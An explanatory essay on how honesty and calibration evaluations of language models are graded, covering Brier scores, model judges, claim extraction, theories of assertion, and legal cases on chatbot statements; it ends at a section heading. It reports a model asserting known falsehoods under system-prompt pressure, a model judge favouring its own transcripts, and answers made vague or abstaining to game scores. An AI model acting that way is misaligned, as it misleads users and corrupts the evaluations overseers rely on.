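# Who decides what an AI asserted when its honesty and calibration are graded

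## From a free-form answer to a score

Honesty and calibration evaluations test how far people can rely on what an AI system tells them. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and training methods. Each result is a number, and computing it requires separate statements, a degree of confidence in each, and a verdict on whether each is true. Prose rarely comes in that form, so it has to be converted by a grader, who may be a person, an organisation or another model.

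### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

A statement is accurate if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. A railway clerk who misreads the timetable and passes on the wrong time is honest but inaccurate. If the clerk tries to send a traveller to the wrong platform but names the right one by mistake, the answer is accurate but dishonest.

Calibration is the match between a speaker's stated confidence and how often the statements are true. About 70 percent of the things a well-calibrated speaker calls 70 percent likely should turn out to be true. Measuring calibration therefore requires many statements.

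Evaluators have often conflated the three. In *The MASK Benchmark*, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy, so more knowledgeable models appear more honest. Accuracy and honesty can diverge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.57 on a closed-book test of factual knowledge, calculated as correct answers minus incorrect ones. This was slightly below its predecessor and ahead of every other Claude model. On MASK, however, it had a lower honesty rate than other recent Claude models, because it was more likely to assert things it recognised as false when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) steered it to do so.

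"Honesty" can also refer to calibration. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests models on classifying astronomical observations, defines honesty as how well a model's evaluation of itself matches its actual correctness. Across 13 models, the more accurate ones rated their own reasoning lower. This result doesn't show whether any of the models said something it did not believe.

Despite its name, "faithful calibration", a measure described in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), is closer to honesty than to calibration in the usual sense. It compares how sure the wording of an answer sounds with a separate measure of the model's confidence. It doesn't check whether the answer is true, so a model that is certain of a falsehood and sounds certain gets full marks.

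### Putting a number on confidence

The standard way to score a stated probability comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing whatever would score well in place of what they expected to happen. In its usual modern form, the Brier score for one statement is

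(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. (The 1950 version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so for yes-or-no events it comes out exactly twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.)

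The score discourages gaming by the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is q but announces p. The forecaster should then expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the score on average.

The Brier score measures both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right. Its Brier score would be 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. Brier's own ten sample forecasts illustrate the opposite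 case. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would have matched the overall rate and scored 0.21 in the modern form. The actual forecasts scored about half that because they separated wet occasions from dry ones.

Accuracy also affects the score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) considers two models that are equally confident when right and equally confident when wrong, but differ in how often they are right. Suppose both state 0.9 when right and 0.6 when wrong. If the first is right 80 percent of the time, its average Brier score is 0.08. If the second is right half the time, it scores 0.185. This gap comes entirely from accuracy, so it isn't evidence that the first model handles uncertainty better. The paper presents this as a simplified limiting case, since real models differ in both confidence and accuracy, but it is reason enough to report accuracy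 next to any calibration score.

All of this assumes that the forecaster supplies p and that everyone knows what "rain" means. With a free-form answer, the grader supplies both the probability and the meaning of the claim. If an answer qualifies a false statement with "probably", a grader who records the word as 0.6 gives it a score of 0.36, and one who records it as 0.8 gives it 0.64. Brier's formula gives forecasters a reason to report their probabilities honestly, but it doesn't constrain a grader who chooses the probability for them.

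### Model judges

Reading thousands of long answers is slow, so the usual grader today is a language model. A language model that does the grading, or one step of it, is called a model judge. It receives the answer with written instructions, and sometimes a reference answer or search results, and returns a label, a score or a list. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes using model judges as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

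They tested 21 such judges, mostly on picking the better of two responses. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with human verdicts, a judge that agrees with the humans 85 percent of the time has a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48. Kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Correcting for chance can hardly account for the whole drop, since even if chance produced agreement half the time, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the humans called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.

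The paper's other main finding, which matters more for honesty grading, is that two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts on every run yet noticeably favoured a response because of its position in the pair. For one of them, Qwen 3 8B, the split between first and second position was 19 percentage points away from even. Getting the same result twice therefore shows only that a judge is repeatable. Model judges can also be influenced by whose work they are grading. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 marked transcripts of bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude had written them, though only by 0.1 points out of 10.

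### The steps of grading

For long answers, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) recommends measuring calibration on separate factual claims, and warns that assessing claims one by one can introduce errors of its own. Those errors can enter at several places. Written out in full, the work goes like this:

1. **Choose the sentences.** The grader decides which parts of the answer count towards the score and which (greetings, advice, opinions) do not.
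2. **Interpret them.** The grader settles on a reading, meaning one defensible interpretation of what the answer asserts. To assert something is to put it forward as true, in such a way that others can hold the speaker to it.
3. **Split them into claims.** A claim is a single statement that the grader writes out and attributes to the answer. Researchers call the production of this list claim extraction, and automated systems often fold the first two steps into it.
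4. **Assign confidence.** Where the answer gives no number, the grader turns its wording into one.
5. **Establish belief**, if the test covers honesty. The usual stand-in is whatever the model answers consistently when someone asks it the question neutrally.
6. **Check truth.** The grader compares each claim with evidence and gives a verdict.
7. **Count abstentions.** An abstention is an answer that declines to commit to any claim on the question. The grader has to reward it, penalise it or leave it out.
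8. **Average.** The grader combines the verdicts into one score per answer, and then one per model.

Five of the eight steps come before anyone checks a fact. A grader with perfect knowledge of the world could still make a mistake in any of them, and better fact-checking at step 6 would not correct it.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the steps matter in practice. It compares five training methods meant to make models more factual. For long answers, the researchers used an automated scorer called VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks each one against web search results. Its basic score is factual precision, P = S/T, where T is the number of extracted claims and S is the number that the evidence supports. T is unsettled even before the checking starts. When the researchers ran the scorer twice on the same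 responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also went through 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims at all.

The later steps also affect the score. VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support for the claim. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the open web, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that wrote at length, and the ranking of the methods changed. Averaging can change the score even more. One of the methods produced a model whose responses often contained no checkable claims, and each such response counted as zero. Leaving those responses out raised the model's precision on one set of questions from 0.101 to 0.781.

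The researchers conclude that choices in the evaluation changed the scores more than the training methods did. The training methods were easy to exceed, since all five were applied to one small model with reduced training budgets and mostly failed to improve it. The absolute differences are more informative. Swapping one reasonable body of evidence for another changed precision by twenty points, which is a lot for such a swap.

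Abstentions need their own scoring step because a model that refuses every question it is not certain about will make no mistakes but be of little use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* therefore recommends reporting accuracy over all questions alongside accuracy over the questions attempted. Accuracy on attempted questions can rise even when a model has learned nothing. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, a method called FLAME made a model decline more often on a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1 to 21.5 percent, while its overall accuracy went from 3.4 to 3.2 percent.

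A grader also can't tell much about a model's calibration from how readily it declines to answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scored the two separately. Claude-4.5-Haiku declined more often than any other model tested, but its calibration was unremarkable. GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly everything and came second on calibration. Errors by the automated classifier that sorted the answers make the exact figures uncertain, but the pattern held in the validation sample. A single "honesty" score that combines the two depends on how much weight the grader gives to each.

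### The bike-lane answer

A small invented case makes the choices easier to see. Someone asks an AI system, "Did the town's bike lanes make cycling safer?" The system replies:

> "Probably, yes. The council's report says injuries fell by about 30 percent, and most residents support the lanes. Similar towns have seen the same effect."

Suppose that the facts are these:

- The council's report gives a fall in injuries of 27 percent.
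- Police records show a fall of 18 percent.
- Of 400 people who chose to answer a survey, 52 percent support the lanes.
- Injuries fell in three of five similar towns.
- A later controlled study, designed to separate the effect of the lanes from other causes, found that they had no effect.

The grader has plenty of undisputed evidence here, but it is hard to know which claims to check against it. The second sentence of the reply might assert only that the report contains a certain figure, in which case 27 is the number to check. It might also assert that injuries fell by that much, and then the police figure of 18 matters too. "Most residents" goes beyond what a survey of volunteers can establish, but a grader could ignore the remark about support because the question was about safety. "The same effect" may mean that injuries fell in other towns, or that bike lanes made them fall. "Probably"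 comes before "yes" and may or may not apply to the sentences that follow. As for honesty, the reply does not show what the system would have said about the lanes if asked differently.

Each of these readings has some merit, and two graders following defensible rules can give the same 25 words nearly opposite scores. They have to agree on what the reply asserted before either can judge whether it was accurate, honest or well calibrated.

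## What counts as having been asserted

A grader of the bike-lane reply has to decide whether the AI vouched for the 30 percent fall in injuries or only reported the council's figure. Philosophers and judges have long faced the same problem with human speakers and given several incompatible answers.

### Three accounts of assertion

Of the many accounts of assertion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, three lead to clearly different treatments of a language model.

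The idea that an assertion expresses a belief goes back at least to Kant. Liars assert things they don't believe, so Max Black and Donald Davidson made the more cautious claim that people who assert that it is raining represent themselves as believing that it is. The usual evidence is G. E. Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because the second half contradicts what the speaker conveyed by asserting the first.

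Commitment accounts define assertion by the responsibility a speaker takes on. C. S. Peirce held that asserting something exposes the speaker to penalties if it turns out to be false. For Robert Brandom, a speaker who asserts something must defend it against reasonable challenges, or take it back if they can't. The assertion also entitles listeners to assert whatever follows from it. In John MacFarlane's version, the speaker can sometimes pass the duty of defending the statement to the source they relied on.

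Robert Stalnaker treats an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which is what everyone in a conversation takes for granted. If nobody objects, later remarks can build on the addition. This doesn't fully define assertion, because suppositions made for the sake of argument enter the common ground in the same way.

On the belief account, a language model can assert something only if it has states that work at least roughly like beliefs. On the commitment account, there must be someone users can hold responsible for the answer, whether that is the model or a company. Stalnaker's account is the easiest to satisfy because it requires only that users treat the answer as settling the question, which they often do.

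Some philosophers define assertion by the rule that governs it. Timothy Williamson's rule is to assert only what one knows, while others require only good justification. Recent experiments favour justification, since most participants accepted false statements as proper to assert when the speaker had good reason to believe them. Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey considers this a proper assertion, although Stella doesn't believe it. An honesty test that compares statements with beliefs would mark Stella as dishonest, and it could do the same to a model that reports the scientific consensus despite leaning the other way. Language models also seem to judge assertions by belief. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked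 models what a speaker could say if her evidence pointed one way and her belief the other, and the models chose the statement that matched her belief.

### Whether a language model asserts anything

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that today's models don't make assertions. They require that a speaker's outputs have a descriptive function, roughly the job of being true or informative, and that the people who deal with the speaker be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict the next word fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second requirement.

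Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024) explains that a speaker can be sanctioned, in the sense relevant to assertion, only if people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to this. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They compare chatbots to a thermometer with a complaint button that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It would be odd to say that such a thermometer asserts the temperature.

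Someone other than the AI might be making the assertion. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, calls language-generating systems "speech actants", meaning that they can compose original messages without necessarily being responsible for them. On this view the responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Nickel's model is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, where the request she speaks is his.

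The comparison is weakest for typical chatbot answers, which matter most for grading. The father knew what his daughter would ask for, but nobody at the developer has seen or approved these answers. Williams and Bayne accept that the proxy view is more plausible for a police department that endorses in advance whatever its automated system writes on traffic fines. Few general-purpose chatbots have such blanket endorsement. Users can also speak through a model, as when someone signs and sends a letter it drafted.

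A German court has nonetheless treated a developer as the speaker. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the Regional Court of Munich held that the AI-written summaries in Google's search results were Google's own words. The court issued a temporary injunction against false statements that tied two publishers to scams. It found that none of the pages cited in the summaries made that link, so there was no other author to blame. But the ruling concerns liability, and a court can hold a company liable for a text without deciding whether the software that wrote it can assert anything.

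Two other positions try to explain why talking to a chatbot feels like conversation. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats it as make-believe. The outputs have no literal meaning, but they have meaning within a game in which the user treats the chatbot as a character. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a calculator. They propose "proto-assertion" instead. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about the day is doing something like asserting, with only part of an adult's understanding. Chatbots also have some of the relevant abilities, such as defending statements, explaining them and withdrawing them under challenge. In two models, researchers found patterns of internal activity that track whether a statement is true, and shifting these patterns made the models treat false statements as true.

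Proto-assertion fits the evidence best, because the abilities in question seem to come in degrees. But a grader can work without settling the dispute, because a user learns the same thing from the sentence "Injuries fell by about 30 percent" whether or not a loss of credibility harms the chatbot. The dispute matters more for interpreting a low honesty score. If models assert nothing, a low score is evidence of an unreliable product rather than a dishonest speaker.

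### Said, implied, presupposed, attributed and pretended

A simple test of what a sentence asserts, based on Moore's paradox, is whether adding "but I don't believe it" makes it absurd. "Injuries fell by about 30 percent, but I don't believe it" is absurd, while "The council's report says injuries fell by about 30 percent, but I don't believe it" is an ordinary remark. Taken alone, the sentence in the bike-lane reply therefore asserts only that the report contains the figure. The report gives 27 percent, so most graders would call that assertion true.

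But the system offered the report as a reason for its answer, "Probably, yes". If it had then disowned the figure, the report would no longer have supported that answer. In context, the reply implies that injuries did fall by about that much, and the police figure of 18 percent counts against that claim. MacFarlane would let the system leave the council to defend the figure, but only where that is appropriate, and it is less appropriate when the figure supports the system's own conclusion. A careful grader would list both claims, marking the one about what the report says as asserted and the one about injuries as implied.

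An AI may cite a source that doesn't contain the claim. In a lawsuit that the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that one of Google's AI summaries wrongly reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. According to the complaint, the sources cited in the summary did not support this. If so, a grader would have to mark the statement false even when treating it only as a report of what the sources said.

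The philosopher Paul Grice called implications of this kind conversational implicatures. Someone who is asked where John spends the summer and replies "Somewhere in Canada" implies that they don't know exactly where. Listeners infer this because they assume a cooperative speaker would have been more specific if possible. But the speaker hasn't asserted it, and could add without contradiction that they know the address but promised not to give it. A harder case is a chatbot that tells a pregnant user, "No study has found that this medicine harms the baby." If nobody has studied the medicine, the sentence is true, but the user will probably conclude that someone has studied it.

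A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The standard test is to negate the sentence and see what it still takes for granted. "The council's report says injuries fell" and "The council's report doesn't say injuries fell" both presuppose that there is a report. By this test, a model that cites an invented source presupposes that the source exists but doesn't assert it. The philosopher J. L. Austin held that a statement about something that doesn't exist is void, like a legal act carried out with the wrong formula. A grading scheme with only true and false has no verdict for a void statement, so the grader has to decide how to mark it.

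A presupposition can also come from the user. Suppose someone asks, "Why did the lanes make cycling safer?" and the system replies, "Mostly because they keep bikes away from trucks." The reply never states that cycling became safer, but answering without objection adds that premise to the common ground, and the user will reasonably take it as confirmed.

Fiction is usually easy to classify. An actor who says on stage that he works in the biology department isn't inviting the audience to believe it, and a false sentence in a short story isn't an error. Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models recognise this kind of difference, which a model judge needs to do. They gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version, a speaker called Robin says this sincerely. In the other, she reads the first half aloud from a school worksheet and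 adds the second half as her own comment, so the sentence makes sense. Reading aloud raised the share of "makes sense" verdicts by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the rise was only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. The rise was also small or absent when Robin's disbelief concerned something not on the worksheet, so the models were responding to what she was reading and not just to the classroom setting.

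The models may have been recalling the textbook puzzle, since Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. How the models interpreted another speaker also did not match what they would say themselves in a given situation. A model judge may therefore recognise a recited sentence and still misjudge a form of pretence that philosophers have not written about.

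Role-play and drafting produce many such cases. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to play a Roman senator and explain the fall of the Republic, and the chatbot gets a date wrong. The first-person claims belong to the character, but the pupil wanted a history lesson and will remember the date. Another user asks for a letter to the newspaper, and the draft reads, "I have cycled here for ten years, and injuries have doubled." Only the user can know whether the claim about cycling is true, but the user never supplied the injury statistic and may well assume the system knew it. A grader who exempts all drafting would miss that error, along with any in the essays and grant applications that people write with chatbots.

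### Lying and misleading

Lying is usually defined as asserting something you believe to be false. People can deceive without lying, by saying something true and leaving the listener to draw a false conclusion. Grice's distinction between saying and implying separates lying from misleading, but it doesn't show that misleading is any better. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul imagines a cook who wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy. He cooks with peanut oil, and when the guest asks about peanuts, he truthfully replies that he didn't put any in. Saul thinks this answer is no better than a lie.

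Whether implications count as assertions determines which claims a grader lists. If only literal statements count, the chatbot that reassured the pregnant user gets full marks. The MASK benchmark, which excludes lies by omission, would not count that answer as a lie either. Training a model to raise such a score could reward evasive answers. If implications count, the grader has to attribute to the model a statement that appears nowhere in the answer. Two careful people may disagree about whether the model implied it, and a grader who wants a low score has an incentive to find more implications.

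### Intention, literal words or a reasonable reader

*Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerned the difference between saying something and implying it. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified under oath at a bankruptcy hearing for his company. A lawyer for a creditor asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston answered that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but for nearly five years Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva, on which he drew checks for more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

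Chief Justice Burger, who wrote the opinion, accepted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably conclude that Bronston had never had a personal account. But the perjury statute covers what witnesses state, not what they imply. If an answer is evasive, the lawyer should notice and ask again. This literal standard appeals to graders because it leaves them the least room to invent assertions.

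Burger's reasons do not carry over well to chatbots. They depend on a trained questioner who can recognise an evasion and follow it up, whereas a chatbot's user often asks because they don't know the subject. In a benchmark there may be no second question. Burger noted that the law of fraud is stricter about misleading truths, because the person making the statements selects and arranges them. A chatbot's answer is closer to that situation. The strongest objection to literal grading is therefore that it gives full marks to true sentences arranged to deceive.

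Literal grading also requires interpretation. The trial judge had given the example of a person who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, answered five. Burger doubted that answer was even "technically true", since the truth of an answer depends on the question. Likewise, "Probably, yes" in the bike-lane reply has no content until the grader connects it to the question about safety.

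Another option is to ask what the speaker meant. On Grice's account, a speaker who means something intends the listener to believe it, partly by recognising that intention. This suits honesty testing because it distinguishes a slip of the tongue from deception. Burger nevertheless refused to let juries guess whether an unresponsive answer was meant to mislead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* explains to prosecutors that the jury considers only whether the witness believed the answer itself.

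The guesswork is worse with a language model, because the grader has to infer what the model meant from what it seems to have known, and a charitable grader can always find a reading that fits. Suppose the model knew about the police figure of 18 percent. The grader might reason that it can't have meant that injuries fell by 30 percent, so it must have meant only that the report gives that number, and grade the reply as honest. The grader would then be excusing the model because of knowledge that should have counted against it, and an honesty test that followed this rule could hardly ever catch a lie.

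The remaining standard is what a reasonable reader would take away. A Georgia court applied it to a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT made up an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), quotes the Georgia test, which asks whether a statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts". The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. It also held, as independent grounds, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and could not show any recoverable damages.

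Few users know as much about the subject of their question as Riehl did. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, he sat on the foundation's board, had seen several warnings that ChatGPT makes things up, and knew that his version's cutoff date was before the lawsuit was filed. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false.

The strongest objection to this standard is that it lets the grader choose the reader. If a general warning is enough to stop a reasonable reader from taking an answer as fact, a chatbot that always carries one never asserts anything, and there is nothing to grade. A grader who assumes a very trusting reader would instead count every loose phrase as a false claim. What a reasonable reader takes as fact may also change over time. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation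 liability*, expects the court's assumption to become harder to sustain as people increasingly rely on AI at work. The same sentence with the same warning could then count as an assertion in a later evaluation but not in an earlier one.

Later litigation has not settled how much a warning matters. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) ruled in July that the activist Robby Starbuck could proceed with a defamation claim in Delaware over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented criminal accusations. Google did not contend that the statements were true. Because Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Starbuck's complaint did not discuss any disclaimer, the judge did not need to decide whether a reasonable reader would have believed the statements.

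The parties' use of the output shows that one standard is hard to apply consistently. To show how far the statements had spread, Starbuck relied on an "admission" by Google's AI that it had given them to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that the admission was unreliable because Starbuck's whole case was that the AI routinely gets facts wrong. Starbuck also described someone who believed, because of one of Google's AI tools, that Starbuck had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol.

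Graders could gather that last kind of evidence systematically, by showing an answer to people like its intended users and asking what they now believe. This would make the reader standard much less arbitrary, although someone would still have to choose the people and word the questions. The reader standard is also closest to the purpose of these evaluations, since users act on what they take an answer to mean. Many readers of the bike-lane reply would probably conclude that the lanes had cut injuries by nearly a third. No sentence in the reply states that, and the controlled study found that the lanes had no effect.

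## Which sentences contain a checkable claim

Even a grader who knows exactly how readers understand an answer can't test every sentence in it. The grader can use injury records to check whether injuries fell by 30 percent, but no record can settle "Cycling should be a pleasure." So the grader first has to sort out which sentences can be checked. Researchers who build fact-checking software have studied this sorting mostly in political speech, and journalists who check politicians' statements do it by hand.

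### Checkable and check-worthy

A claim is checkable if evidence could show it to be true or false. It is check-worthy if it is also important enough to justify the effort. "The council's report has a blue cover" is checkable, but hardly anyone would think it worth checking.

Journalists have to consider importance because they can't check everything. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) lists the criteria that the American site PolitiFact applies. The only criterion about checkability is whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact. PolitiFact's staff also consider whether the statement seems misleading, whether it is significant, whether people are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true.

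Early software combined the two ideas in the same way. ClaimBuster, a system trained on televised American debates, scored each sentence for how much it deserved checking. The people who labeled its training sentences had to judge whether the public would want to know if each one was true. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) objects that importance is subjective and changes with the news. Claims about the European Union, for instance, became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum. The paper also reports that the ClaimBuster team selected labels that matched its own, so agreement among the remaining labels doesn't show that outsiders would agree.

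Konstantinovskiy and colleagues worked with Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, on a scheme that ignores importance. Full Fact's earlier definition of a claim, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", had proved insufficient, so volunteers instead put each sentence into one of seven categories. The researchers then tried a narrow and a broad way of deciding which categories count as claims. The examples in this table are invented:

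| Category | Example | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, past or present | "Injuries fell by 30 percent." | Claim | Claim |
| Correlation or causation | "The lanes made cycling safer." | Not a claim | Claim |
| Current laws or rules | "Cyclists must use the lanes." | Not a claim | Claim |
| Prediction | "Injuries will fall again next year." | Left out | Claim |
| Personal experience | "I feel safer on my bike." | Left out | Not a claim |
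| Other type of claim | "Most residents support the lanes." | Not a claim | Not a claim |
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | Not a claim | Not a claim |

The researchers adopted the broad version because Full Fact's staff didn't want to miss claims. Even this version leaves out the "other" category, which includes quotations, voting records and public opinion, because the volunteers often disagreed about such sentences and Full Fact writes about them less often. The second reason is a judgement of importance, which the researchers had set out to avoid. A grader who followed this rule would ignore the remark about residents' support in the bike-lane reply, although a proper survey could settle it.

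CheckThat!, an annual competition for research teams that began in 2018, has gradually moved away from this problem. Its early editions included a task on finding check-worthy claims. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the first step of fact-checking, and defines it as deciding whether a claim merits human effort, but it is not among the three tasks for 2026. Teams had to find the scientific paper behind a social media post, verify claims about numbers and dates, or write a full fact-checking article. In the last two tasks, the organisers supplied the claims.

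Checkability is a better starting point than importance for grading AI answers. Software can go through every sentence, so the grader doesn't need to skip any to save effort, and a grader who can't drop claims as unimportant has one less way to influence the score. But a trivial slip then counts as much as a wrong answer to the user's question, unless the grader also gives the claims different weights.

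### Agreement between annotators

Whether people can apply a definition consistently is usually tested by giving several annotators the same sentences. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure, because annotators who nearly always choose the same label will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Norman and colleagues used for model judges, handles only two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction for any number, even if each of them labels only part of the material:

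α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is how often the annotators' labels differ, and D_e is how often they would differ if someone assigned the same labels at random. Alpha has the same scale as kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested requiring at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

For example, in a study by Markowitz and colleagues, two of the researchers independently judged whether each of 513 statements checked by PolitiFact also appeared in a *Washington Post* database. They agreed on 476, or 92.8 percent, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is about 0.072. Since about 77 percent of the statements were in the database, random labels in those proportions would differ about 35 percent of the time (2 × 0.774 × 0.226). Alpha is therefore roughly 1 − 0.072/0.35, or 0.79, close to the published figure of 0.797.

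Full Fact's 80 volunteers agreed much less. They sorted 6,304 sentences from British political television into seven categories, with an alpha of 0.46. The researchers then reduced the categories to "claim" and "not a claim". Using the same labels, alpha was 0.70 when only statements of quantity counted as claims and 0.53 under a broader definition. Much of the apparent improvement came from the narrow definition, because statements of quantity tend to contain numbers and are easy to recognise. A grader who chose the definition with the highest agreement would have to ignore "The lanes made cycling safer", which is what the user of the bike-lane system wanted to know about.

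Researchers can also raise agreement by discarding difficult sentences. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues kept only those on which a majority agreed, leaving 4,777 for training and testing their software. The software scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that combines missed claims and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. That score is little evidence of how well it would handle the quarter of sentences that people found hardest to classify.

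### How Claimify selects and interprets sentences

AI answers contain more advice and general background than political television does, and their sentences often depend on the user's question. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a system designed for such answers. Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and uses a language model to process each sentence in three stages.

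In the first stage, selection, the model drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable, trims those that are partly verifiable and keeps the rest whole. In a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number. It drops recommendations, general introductions and speculation, such as a statement that something "could revolutionize transplantation".

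Dropping speculation makes sense when checking facts today, but it causes a problem when measuring calibration. Sentences with "could" and "might" often contain a model's expressions of uncertainty, so a grader who removes them will measure calibration only on the more confident sentences. Predictions raise a similar problem. Full Fact's broad version counts them as claims, and Brier designed his score specifically for them. If a prediction names a date and a definite outcome, evidence will eventually settle it, so the grader can wait instead of calling it uncheckable.

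The second stage is disambiguation. A sentence can be ambiguous because a word or phrase has several possible referents, as "they" and "next year" often do, or because its grammar allows several readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the surrounding text describes A as a solar panel maker and B as a company that reduces farms' water use, readers would probably choose the second meaning. If it only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", readers would have no basis for choosing.

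Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would likely agree on the correct interpretation. This is close to the reasonable-reader standard that the Georgia court applied to ChatGPT, but when readers would disagree, Claimify extracts no claim, so the grader doesn't have to decide which reader is reasonable. The weakness is that a language model guesses what readers would think, without any readers taking part. Metropolitansky and Larson leave it to future work to develop ways of measuring how accurately the model detects ambiguity.

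A substantial drawback of the rule is that Claimify drops a whole sentence, including any clear parts, if it can't resolve one ambiguity in it. One discarded example begins by attributing a claim about solar power to CNN and ends by saying that solar "could dominate the US electricity grid". The model couldn't determine whether the second part was CNN's view or the writer's.

The bike-lane reply contains the same construction: "The council's report says injuries fell by about 30 percent, and most residents support the lanes." The report might be the source for both statements or only for the first. If Claimify treated this ambiguity as unresolvable, it would discard the injury figure, whose source is clear, and the grader would never check it. A model could benefit from writing vaguely, since sentences that Claimify drops can't lower its score.

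The third stage, decomposition, turns whatever is left into separate claims that make sense on their own. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, so a reviewer can see which words it added. If the question is about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer includes "John has called for peace", the claim may become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

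Metropolitansky and Larson also require the source text to entail each claim, so that the claim must be true if the text is. By their automated check, 99 percent of Claimify's claims met this requirement. The requirement effectively rules out claims that the text only suggests, such as the bike-lane reply's suggestion that injuries really did fall by about 30 percent. So Claimify applies a reader standard to ambiguous words and something close to a literal standard to everything else.

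### Testing Claimify against human labels

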